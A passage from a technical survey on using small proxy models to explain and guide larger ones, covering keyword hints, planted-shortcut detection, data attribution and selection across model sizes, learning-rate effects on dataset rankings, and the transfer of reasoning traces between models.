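Here $R$ is the answer, $Q$ the question and $C$ the document. On a dataset of questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. The researchers also compared their faster methods, which include the use of small proxies, with sentences that people had marked as important. Agreement with the human marks held up better than agreement with the large model's own scores. We would expect this if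 small and large models can both find the relevant evidence but have different idiosyncrasies.

A fault that only the target model has is harder to find with a proxy. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on old support tickets, and the model learns to answer "refund" whenever a message contains a certain form number. A proxy that never saw those tickets will ignore the number, so its explanation will give the number a score near zero. If the number changes the target's answer, the two models will disagree and the user will know to explain the target directly. But if the proxy also answers "refund" for other reasons, the answers will match and the user will have no warning that the explanation misses the number's effect on the target.

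The poisoning and *DETAIL* experiments put the fault in the prompt, which both models receive. A direct test would put a fault in the target's training, leave the proxy unchanged, and check whether the proxy's explanations reveal it.

### AMPLIFY and keywords as hints

Researchers were using small models' explanations to improve larger models' answers before GPT-4o existed. *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (Krishna, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced AMPLIFY, a four-step method that adds keywords to the examples in a prompt. The paper used GPT-2 and BERT, older language models with little more than 100 million parameters each, as proxies for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5.

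1. Choose a proxy and, optionally, fine-tune it on the task.
2. Find questions that the target answers wrongly, and keep those on which the proxy is most confidently wrong.
3. Use the proxy's gradients to score how much each word supports the correct answer, and take the five highest-scoring words.
4. Put each question into the prompt with its correct answer and a sentence saying that these five words are important clues to it.

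Across seven tasks, GPT-3.5 averaged 72.7% accuracy with AMPLIFY, compared with 60.8% with ordinary examples and 62.9% with examples that included human-written reasoning steps. The largest gains came on small tests. On Snarks, a test of recognizing sarcasm, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 91.6%. The percentages suggest that the test had 36 questions, which would make the gain six more correct answers. On GSM8K, keywords helped much less than human-written reasoning, with 27.4% accuracy compared with 43.5%.

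The proxies were poor at the tasks themselves. Even after fine-tuning, GPT-2 scored 47.2% on Snarks, where guessing gives 50%, and 29.1% on CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question. Krishna and colleagues varied the proxy and measured GPT-3.5's average accuracy with each:

| Proxy | Without fine-tuning | After 10 rounds | After 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 72.7 |
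| BERT | 68.0 | 69.0 | 70.7 |

They conclude that fine-tuning may often be unnecessary. The averages only weakly support this, because GPT-2 without fine-tuning produced an average gain of 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 for the best version. On three of the seven tasks, GPT-3.5 did worse with the GPT-2 version than with ordinary examples.

Much of AMPLIFY's gain may also come from the choice of examples. When Krishna and colleagues picked examples at random and kept the keywords, GPT-3.5 averaged 62.0%, barely above the 60.8% for ordinary prompts. They did not separate the two effects by testing the specially chosen examples without keywords.

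Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Self-AMPLIFY*, came closer to separating them. They gave every method the same examples and compared keywords from BERT (proxy explanations) with keywords from the target itself (oracle explanations), using the attribution method DeepLift for both. The table averages their accuracy figures over five datasets and two ways of choosing examples.

| Target | No keywords | BERT's keywords | Target's own keywords |
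|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 50.8 | 58.0 | 57.6 |

The target's own explanations were better for Mistral but not for Zephyr. These results come from single runs, and two of the test sets had fewer than 40 questions, so the differences between the last two columns are uncertain. BERT's keywords helped Zephyr on CommonsenseQA even though BERT answered only 20.9% of those questions correctly, about the same as guessing.

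In a further experiment with ten runs per setting, Bhan and colleagues gave Mistral random words as keywords. Mistral averaged 54.6% with random words and 57.5% to 57.7% with real keywords, so the choice of words made a difference of about three points. Asking Mistral to name its own keywords worked as well as computing them with Kernel SHAP or DeepLift.

AMPLIFY's keywords are better understood as hints about the task than as an explanation of GPT-3.5. They come from another model and support the correct answer on questions GPT-3.5 got wrong, so they cannot describe why it answered as it did. A list of words may in any case reveal little about a model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation of a Llama model by giving them to DeepSeek-R1 as a judge. Lists of important tokens lowered the judge's exact-match score by 0.1 points, while important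 sentences raised it by 3.9 and the Llama model's reasoning text raised it by 17.9.

### When the target's own explanation misses the fault

A proxy explanation can also fail because the explanation method would have failed even on the target itself. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this by planting faults in image classifiers and explaining those classifiers directly, without a proxy.

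They worked with X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In one version, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, so that a model could learn to recognize the tag instead of the bones. The other planted signals were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images from other classes and counted how often the model's prediction switched to the class associated with that signal. They called a model faulty if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

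They then tested four feature-attribution methods, which produce a map of the pixels that mattered, and compared the maps on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, they found the following:

- On tagged images, the faulty model's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to a map that highlighted only the tag. Someone who suspected the tag could therefore confirm the problem.
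- On images without the tag, three of the methods gave a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 between the faulty model's maps and the normal model's. The fourth, guided backpropagation, gave 0.75.
- On tagged images, the normal model's maps also resembled the map of the tag, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, although this model did not rely on the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second result that the maps do not reveal an unknown fault. The numbers alone support this less clearly, because the researchers describe similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, so the two models' maps did look different. But an engineer checking a single model has no normal version to compare it with, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag that isn't there. The third result is a separate problem, because it could lead the engineer to reject a sound model. For the blurred background, none of the methods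 worked reliably even when the researchers knew what to look for.

A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, tested whether people could find the fault. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, a pixel-map method, the study included TCAV, which measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user names, and influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. The median ratings were:

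| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating by a point, but none led participants to reject it. Influence functions lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the two models apart. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV explanations rated the faulty model below the midpoint.

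These results may not apply fully to language models. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar experiment on text, by Bastings and colleagues, in which success depended on the task, the planted signal and the dataset. A spurious word, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, may also be easier to recognize than a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown spurious signals, and its subtitle suggests, more optimistically, that some of them may be effective.

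When a proxy explanation misses a fault, comparing it with the target's own explanation can show whether the proxy is the cause. In the support-ticket example, if the target's explanation highlights the form number and the proxy's does not, the user needs a different proxy. If both omit it, a better proxy won't help, and the user needs a different method or different inputs. A user who already suspects the form number can test it without an explanation, by adding the number to a few dozen messages and counting how often the target's answer changes.

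## Small models used to trace and choose training data for larger ones

The direct way to find out what a dataset contributes to a model is to train the model with and without it, but this is too expensive to repeat many times with a large model. Developers therefore train small models on each candidate dataset and assume that a large model would respond in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry tested this assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization* and found that it usually holds, even for a proxy trained with 175 times less compute than the target. But Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a small change in one training setting can reverse a proxy's ranking of two datasets.

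### The same datasets at different model sizes

Khaddaj and colleagues used a language model with 760 million parameters as the target, the largest they were able to study. Their smallest proxy had 40 million. They trained models of each size on ten datasets. Six came from existing sources, such as Wikipedia, books and files of Markdown code. Algorithms selected the other four, and one of those algorithms was designed to choose the text that hurt performance most. They then measured each model's loss on six test sets. Loss falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A proxy is useful here if the datasets that give it a low loss also give the target a low loss.

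The losses of the 57-million-parameter model closely followed those of the target. This proxy has 13 times fewer parameters than the target and trained on about 13 times less text, so it used roughly 170 times less compute. That ratio is uncertain, because the paper's appendix describes the small model in the same plot as having about 80 million parameters and using 85 times less compute.

The smallest proxy, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, still tracked the target well on four of the six test sets. It did worse on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, and on TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions.

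A proxy can be informative even when it can't do the task. On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, some small models answered no better than chance, yet their losses still correlated strongly with the target's. This is possible because loss can change when accuracy doesn't. Suppose a small model trained on dataset A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.24 and the most likely wrong answer 0.30. Trained on dataset B, it gives them 0.20 and 0.32. The model is wrong both times, so its accuracy is the same, but its loss is lower with A. If A is also better for the large model, the small model's loss has correctly identified the better dataset.

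These results concern average loss over a test set. On individual test questions, the agreement depended on the task. The proxy's loss tracked the target's on the great majority of HellaSwag questions but on fewer SQuAD questions.

### Datamodels and their score

A comparison of whole datasets doesn't identify the examples that made the difference. Data attribution tries to do this by giving every training example a score for its effect on a particular prediction. Khaddaj and colleagues used linear datamodels. These are linear surrogates, as in LIME, but they predict the loss on one test example $z$ from which examples are present in the training set $D$:

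$$\hat f_z(D) = \sum_{i \in D} \tau(z)_i$$

Here $\tau(z)_i$ is the weight of training example $i$. In an invented example, four training photos A, B, C and D have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for one test photo. To check the weights, someone trains a separate model on each pair of training photos and records its actual loss on the test photo.

| Training photos | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
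|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.3 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 0.5 | 0.45 | 2 | 2 |
| B, C | 0.6 | 0.70 | 3 | 4 |
| A, D | 0.7 | 0.90 | 4 | 5 |
| B, D | 0.8 | 0.65 | 5 | 3 |
| C, D | 1.0 | 1.10 | 6 | 6 |

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. With $m$ subsets and a rank difference of $d$ in each row, it is

$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.83$$

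A score of 1 means the datamodel ranks the subsets correctly, and random weights score about 0. Researchers normally use many random subsets of a large training set and average the score over many test examples. For a proxy explanation, the weights come from the small model and the actual losses from the large one. The LDS therefore tests the explanation directly against the target, but this takes a lot of compute because researchers must retrain the target on every subset.

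The most direct way to get the weights is to train many models on random subsets and fit a linear regression to their losses. Khaddaj and colleagues used a cheaper approximation called TRAK. It treats a trained network as if its output changed in proportion to small changes in its parameters, which makes a formula from logistic regression applicable:

$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top$$

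The vector $\phi(z)$ is a compressed form of the gradient, which measures how the output for $z$ changes with each parameter. $\Phi$ stacks these vectors for all the training examples. A training example gets a large weight if its gradient resembles the test example's, but gradient directions that are common throughout the data count for less. The researchers averaged the result over eight separately trained networks for images and three for text.

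The researchers measured the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photos, datamodels from the target model scored 0.21. Those from every proxy scored at least 0.19, including the proxies that the researchers describe as 1,000 times smaller. The appendix, however, lists about 240,000 parameters for the smallest network and 181 million for the largest, a ratio of about 750. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the score dropped sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller than the target.

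Since random weights score about zero, the proxies kept roughly 90% of the oracle's advantage over random. But the oracle is weak, since for a test photo with a score of 0.21, the datamodel accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranks. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute this to the estimation methods and the randomness of training, which makes two runs on the same subset give different losses. They also warn that a better method might show a different relation between model size and quality. If a future oracle scored 0.60, we don't know whether a tiny proxy would score 0.55 or stay at 0.19.

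The training images that the datamodels rated most helpful and most harmful for particular photos also largely overlapped across model sizes. The text examples are harder to interpret. For SQuAD, some of the most helpful passages at each size were in question-and-answer form, including an Australian nature quiz and a page about city government. Others, such as a list of tips for visiting Disneyland, had no obvious connection to the task.

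### Choosing examples with a proxy

Researchers can also use attribution scores to select training data. Khaddaj and colleagues used DsDm, a method that averages each training example's weight over sample questions from a task and keeps the examples with the lowest averages. The datamodel predicts that training on these examples will give the lowest loss. They applied the method to a pool of 80 million passages to choose the 7.5 million or so needed to train the 760-million-parameter target model.

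They computed the weights with models of 125, 350 and 760 million parameters. With all three, the target did much better than with randomly chosen passages, both on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story excerpt. The researchers report that the benefit starts to drop when the proxy uses a quarter of the target's training compute. That is roughly the 350-million-parameter model; the 125-million-parameter model uses 1/34 of the target's compute. Three sizes are too few to locate the decline more precisely, but it begins at a much smaller gap than the 175-fold one at which whole-dataset losses still correlated.

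The savings are also smaller than the training figures suggest, because most of the work is in scoring the pool. The paper's cost estimates for a single run of each proxy give these ratios:

| Proxy | Training compute, target = 1 | Total cost of selection, as a multiple of training the target |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.03 | 6 |
| 350M | 0.23 | 18 |
| 760M (the target's own size) | 1 | 38 |

Using the 350-million-parameter proxy reduces the compute needed for selection by a factor of only 2.2. Even with the smallest proxy, selecting the data takes six times as much compute as training the target once, and averaging over three runs triples that. The method would be worthwhile for a much larger target, since training an 8-billion-parameter model would take about six times as much compute as one selection run with the 350-million-parameter proxy. But Khaddaj and colleagues did not test whether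 the selected data would help a model of that size.

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested targets with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They had each proxy select 5% of Dolly, a set of instructions with responses, and fine-tuned the target on the selection. They scored the examples with TracIn, which multiplies the gradients of a training example and a validation example at several points in training and adds up the products. A positive total means training on one example tends to help with the other. The table shows the target's average score on three benchmarks.

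| Target | Target's own selection | Small model from the same family | Compressed copy of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.05 | 47.35 | 48.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.16 | 44.12 | 47.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.69 | 63.81 | 65.32 |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.22 | 59.06 | 61.62 |

The target scored 0.9 to 2.2 points lower with data selected by the small models, which have 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, than with data it selected itself. The table has no row for random selection, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of selection the small models kept. The compressed copies did better than the small models but were much larger, with 2.5 to 5.8 billion parameters. Three of them beat the target's own selection. So the target's own gradients are not a perfect guide to the data it needs, although Chen and colleagues don't give margins of error for these averages.

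They built their own compressed proxies because ordinary compression can change attribution scores without much affecting performance. In a small test network, light compression left the loss nearly unchanged, but the ranking of influential examples drifted from the original much faster. Two models can therefore predict about equally well while their gradients identify different training examples as influential, so choosing a proxy by its benchmark score does not prevent this problem.

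### DataDecide and the choice between 25 datasets

Many developers compare whole datasets instead of scoring individual examples. The ten datasets in *Small-to-Large Generalization* make this look easier than it is, because they include material as different as books and Markdown code. A strong correlation may come mainly from the most extreme datasets, but developers often have to choose between two similar versions of the same web text.

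Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested choices of this kind in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models across 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and 3 random seeds. Several of the datasets were variants of one another with different filters or mixtures. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave the small model a better score also did so for the 1-billion-parameter model. They call the share of correct choices "decision accuracy".

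Comparing models at 150 million parameters correctly identified the better dataset for the target size in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, or about 240, compared with 150 for a coin toss. Some of the 60 errors probably did little harm. On most tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy between identical runs at the target size was up to 2 percentage points for some datasets, so many pairs may have been practically tied.

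The compute a proxy needed varied greatly by benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, proxies were reliable with 100,000 times less compute than the target. HellaSwag required far more compute, and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, predictions became useful only partway through the target's own training. Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer often helped, for the same reason that chance-level proxies were useful. This change raised decision accuracy from a trivial level to 80% on two coding tests too hard for the small models, but it did not help on two mathematics tests.

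Ranking datasets at one model size cannot show whether one dataset will overtake another as models grow. Suppose dataset A gives a loss of $2.5 + 1/\sqrt{C}$ with compute $C$, and dataset B gives $2.4 + 1.5/\sqrt{C}$. At $C = 4$ the losses are 3.00 and 3.15, so A looks better. At $C = 100$ they are 2.60 and 2.55, so B is better. Developers can try to predict this by training small models of several sizes on each dataset and extending the loss curve. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of that approach, and none led to better decisions than ranking at a single small size with the same compute. They infer from the 80% figure that relatively few datasets overtake one another, but they also report that the measured curves cross often and that real crossings are hard to distinguish from noise.

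### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Khaddaj and colleagues, like Magnusson and colleagues, trained their models with settings that did not depend on the dataset. Wang and colleagues object that in AI companies, a data team picks a dataset and a training team then tunes the settings for it. The best dataset is therefore the one that produces the best large model after tuning, which may not be the one that does best with fixed settings.

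The most important setting was the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters on DCLM, a widely used web dataset, and on a version of it that they had filtered more strictly for repetitive text. DCLM gave a lower loss and better benchmark results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at a slightly higher rate.

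A single training step shows how this can happen. The step moves the parameters $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla\ell(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss on the training data. A Taylor expansion with two terms gives the approximate change in the loss on separate validation data:

$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\,a + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,b$$

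$$a = \nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell, \qquad b = \nabla\ell^\top H\,\nabla\ell$$

The alignment $a$ is large if a step that improves the model on the training data also improves it on the validation data. The curvature $b$ measures how quickly this benefit shrinks as the step gets longer. In its formula, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. The curvature term contains $\eta^2$, so it is negligible at low learning rates and grows faster than the alignment term as the rate rises.

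Suppose the first dataset has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature of 8, and the second has 0.8 and 2. The changes in validation loss are:

| Dataset | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First ($a = 1.0$, $b = 8$) | −0.0096 | −0.060 |
| Second ($a = 0.8$, $b = 2$) | −0.0079 | −0.070 |

The first dataset reduces the loss more at a rate of 0.01, and the second does so at 0.1. They tie where the difference in alignment equals the difference in curvature effects:

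$$\eta^* = \frac{2(a_1 - a_2)}{b_1 - b_2} = \frac{2 \times 0.2}{6} \approx 0.067$$

The more closely two datasets are aligned, the lower the rate at which they can change places. Similar datasets are therefore especially vulnerable to changing places, and a developer is most likely to need an experiment for these datasets.

### Training the proxy with a tiny learning rate

Wang and colleagues propose training the proxy with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$. The curvature term then has little effect, and the ranking depends mainly on alignment, which they found stable across model sizes. The rate cannot be arbitrarily low, because computers round off very small parameter changes.

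The expansion explains why rankings flip, but it doesn't show that the ranking at a tiny rate is the right one. In the worked example, the rate that reduces the loss most is $a/b$, which is 0.125 for the first dataset and 0.4 for the second. The loss drops by 0.0625 and 0.16 at those rates, so a developer who tuned the rate separately for each dataset would get a better result from the second, even though the first ranks higher at a tiny rate. A single step is a poor model of a whole training run, so this doesn't refute the proposal, but the case for tiny rates has to come from experiments.

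Those experiments took more than 20,000 training runs. Wang and colleagues tested 23 datasets, including mixtures of different sources, well-known web collections, and versions with stricter or looser filters. For each dataset, they tuned the large model's learning rate, batch size (how many examples each step uses) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). They then compared the resulting ranking of the datasets with the ranking from small models trained under fixed settings.

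With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small models and the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large was below 0.75. With rates below $10^{-4}$, it exceeded 0.92 for all three types of proxy. The highest reported correlation, above 0.95, came from using the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 to predict the order of datasets for Pythia-1B. Choosing the top few datasets with a proxy trained at a standard rate could leave the large model's loss more than 0.25 above the best achievable. Tiny rates nearly eliminated this gap.

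The researchers also tested the explanation based on alignment by adding up the alignment between training and validation gradients over a proxy's first 2,000 steps and ranking the datasets by the total. This ranking kept a correlation of about 0.88 with the tuned target even at higher learning rates, where the correlation based on the proxy's own loss fell below 0.4. The small model's gradients were therefore still useful at learning rates where its final loss was misleading.

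A tiny learning rate also makes results vary less between random seeds, so developers need fewer repeat runs. Each run can be shorter too, because the ranking settles early. With a 70-million-parameter proxy, the correlation was already above 0.95 after 3,000 of 11,000 training steps.

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem, but only for random-feature models, which are simple networks whose inner features are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the final layer. If such a model is wide enough and its learning rate is low enough, it will, with high probability, rank two datasets the same way an infinitely wide model would. The proof also requires the model to train long enough to come close to its best fit. The language-model proxies aren't trained that long, since Wang and colleagues say that training at such low rates converges too slowly. The theorem makes the method more plausible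 but doesn't guarantee that it works for language models.

The experiments also have limits. No target model had more than about 1 billion parameters, and every model saw its training text only once. The main measure was loss on the Pile, a large text collection, and ten of the 23 datasets were mixtures from the Pile. Alignment is higher for training data that resembles the validation data, so this may have been a favorable test. However, tiny learning rates also improved the rankings on most of the separate benchmarks.

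Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with the high correlations in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, which show that a small model can predict how a larger one will respond to very different datasets when the training procedure is the same for all. The correlations don't establish whether a small model can also predict which of two similar datasets will work better once engineers have tuned the larger model for each.

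### Tests at larger scale

Other comparisons of pretraining data, the general text on which developers first train a model, have used somewhat larger target models. *FLUX* (2026) compared three web datasets using models of 530 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the datasets ranked in the same order by average benchmark score at every size. However, the developers of the winning dataset ran the comparison, and three datasets can keep the same order more easily than 25. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compared more datasets, using models of 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The order of conventional web datasets was mostly stable, but MixtureVitae, which contains a lot of instructions and reasoning text, rose from near the bottom to the middle as the models grew, so a developer who relied on the smallest models would have discarded it.

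Repeated text creates another problem, which Wang and colleagues left for future work. When there is too little good text, developers train on the same text several times and use small models to decide how often. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model did better with 36 passes through a Wikipedia-based dataset than with 24. For an 80-million-parameter model, little more than twice the size, 24 passes were better, by 0.139 in loss. The order reverses whenever the increase in size shifts the loss difference toward the other option by more than the small model's margin. Measuring the small model more carefully gives a better estimate of its margin but no information about the shift.

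For fine-tuning, which needs much less compute, researchers have tested larger target models. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to search for good subsets of a fine-tuning dataset, then trained the 7-billion-parameter version on them. The small and large models' rankings of the subsets had a correlation of 0.82. Subsets that did well on the small model tended to remain competitive on the large one, but their exact order changed.

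*SPICE* (2026) used proxies with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters to select a tenth of the fine-tuning data for models with about 70 billion. The large models did at least as well with the selected data as with all of it. The paper doesn't compare these selections with ones made by a model that large, because the researchers considered that too expensive. The proxy's family also mattered. Qwen2 7B did worse with data selected by Llama 2 7B than with data it selected itself, even though the two models are the same size.

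### From datasets to single predictions

A ranking of datasets explains how data affects a model overall, not why it made a single prediction. Finding that a dataset improves a small model's answers to science questions may be enough to decide what to train a larger model on. It doesn't reveal which passages led the larger model to a particular wrong answer about photosynthesis. Datamodels address single predictions, but Khaddaj and colleagues measured the LDS only for images, where even the oracle scored 0.21. For text, they tested whether the selected data improved average performance, which can happen even if the datamodel's weights for individual answers are poor.

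An earlier study, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), compared influential passages across language models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how the probability of a given response would change if a certain passage had slightly more weight in training. The estimate uses the trained model's gradients and the curvature of the loss, so it requires no retraining.

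The most influential passages for the 810-million-parameter model tended to share words with the prompt or the response, while those for the 52-billion-parameter model were more often related by theme. Someone who used the small model as a proxy to trace a single answer from the large one would therefore tend to find text with the same wording and miss text with the same ideas.

The difference depends on the type of response. When the response completed a famous quotation, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the top 100 passages at every model size all contained nearly identical text. A small proxy may therefore be enough to find the source of a memorized sentence.

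*Under the Influence* (2026) draws a similar distinction in grammar, although its GPT-2 models were small. As scale increased, influence functions found more passages with related structures for the rule that governs words like "herself". The paper predicts that the influential examples will stay more consistent for sentences that begin with "there is" or "there are", which a model can learn as a fixed pattern.

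## One model's reasoning given to another

A reasoning trace is an explanation in prose, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Feature attributions and datamodels are sets of scores, but a trace can go straight into another model's prompt. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested the effects of sharing traces this way in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* The model that wrote the trace is the proxy, and the one that receives it is the target. On a set of medical calculations, shared traces raised agreement between models from 25% to 66%. Average accuracy stayed at about 40% or below, so a good part of that agreement was on wrong answers.

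### Four ways to supply a trace

The study used five open models: Nvidia's 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, OpenThinker-7B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and DAPO-Qwen-32B from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. All but GPT-OSS-20B derive from Alibaba's Qwen models. This shared origin may have helped the reasoning transfer, because *CoT-X* (2025) found across 64 pairings that traces transfer better between models of the same family.

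Pal and colleagues took 100 questions from each of two datasets. In MedCalc-Bench, the model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical value, which must match the official answer exactly. In Instruction Induction, the model gets five pairs of inputs and outputs and describes the rule that connects them. The description is scored by text similarity, so a partly right answer gets partial credit.

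Each model answered under four conditions:

- **No trace.** The part of the prompt reserved for reasoning is empty.
- **Own trace.** The model writes its own reasoning, either by always taking the most likely next token or by sampling.
- **Transferred trace.** Another model's reasoning replaces its own.
- **Ensembled trace.** Two models each propose three continuations of up to 15 tokens. A third model adds the one it finds least surprising to the trace, and the process repeats until one of the writers signals that it has finished.

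The third model measures surprise by perplexity. For a continuation with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_m$ it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(w_i \mid \text{everything before } w_i)\Big)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Choosing the lowest perplexity should remove one model's odd phrasing, but it favors conventional steps whether or not they are correct.

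A receiver could copy the answer from the end of a trace. To prevent this, Pal and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini delete every sentence that stated a result or conclusion and leave the rest unchanged. This makes copying harder, but if the trace still ends with the right formula and the patient's numbers filled in, the receiver only has to do the arithmetic.

### Agreement on right and wrong answers

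Accuracy is the share of answers that match the official answer. Consistency is the share of pairs of models that give the same answer. Suppose the official answer is 58 and five models working alone answer 58, 58, 62, 71 and 49. Accuracy is 0.4, and one of the ten pairs matches, so consistency is 0.1. If all five then answer 62 after reading a trace that uses the wrong formula, consistency rises to 1.0 and accuracy falls to zero.

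Ensembled traces raised consistency from 25% to 66% on MedCalc-Bench, but only from 54% to 62% on Instruction Induction. The 66% peak probably came from an ensemble in which GPT-OSS-20B chose the sentences, since Pal and colleagues report that these ensembles were the most consistent.

At least 25 of the 66 percentage points of agreement, more than a third, must have been on wrong answers. Two models can agree on the right answer only if both are right, so the share of such pairs cannot exceed average accuracy, which was at most 41% in every condition. Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been right, because the developers of MedCalc-Bench later corrected some of the official answers. Pal and colleagues rechecked their results against the corrected version and found the same trends in consistency, but this is a weak check because consistency compares the models' answers only with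 one another.

The text of the trace seems to have mattered more than which model read it. When the same model answered once with its most likely trace and once with a sampled one, the two answers matched only 20% to 50% of the time.

### Which models gain and which lose

The table shows accuracy on MedCalc-Bench after o4-mini had removed the stated answers. Each column is a model that answered the questions.

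| Source of the trace | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B | DAPO 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| The model itself | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
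| QwQ and DAPO, chosen by GPT-OSS | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

QwQ-32B's trace raised the 1.5B model's score from 0.14 to 0.34. The 1.5B model's trace lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 0.43 to 0.24, although GPT-OSS-20B scores 0.45 with no trace. Each score comes from 100 questions and has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so these two changes are large enough to trust, but many of the smaller differences are not.

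Models given another model's reasoning trace mostly ended up about as accurate as the model that wrote it. With OpenThinker's traces, all five models scored between 0.21 and 0.26, and OpenThinker itself scored 0.24. The 1.5B model's traces had less influence. The two 32B models scored 0.30 and 0.34 with them, more than twice the 1.5B model's own accuracy, so they must have ignored or corrected some of the reasoning.

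The most accurate model does not always write the most helpful reasoning traces. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models growing portions of 84,000 traces from 12 larger models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked 11th by how much its traces helped the small models. The comparison covered only problems that all 12 had solved, so wrong answers cannot explain the ranking. A more likely cause is that strong models skip steps that weaker models need.

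### Copying the answer or following the reasoning

Pal and colleagues also report results with the stated answers left in the traces. The smallest model scored 0.39 with GPT-OSS-20B's full traces, 0.26 with the answers removed, and about 0.14 with its own traces, so more than half of its gain came from reading the answer. Removing the answers made no consistent difference for the larger models.

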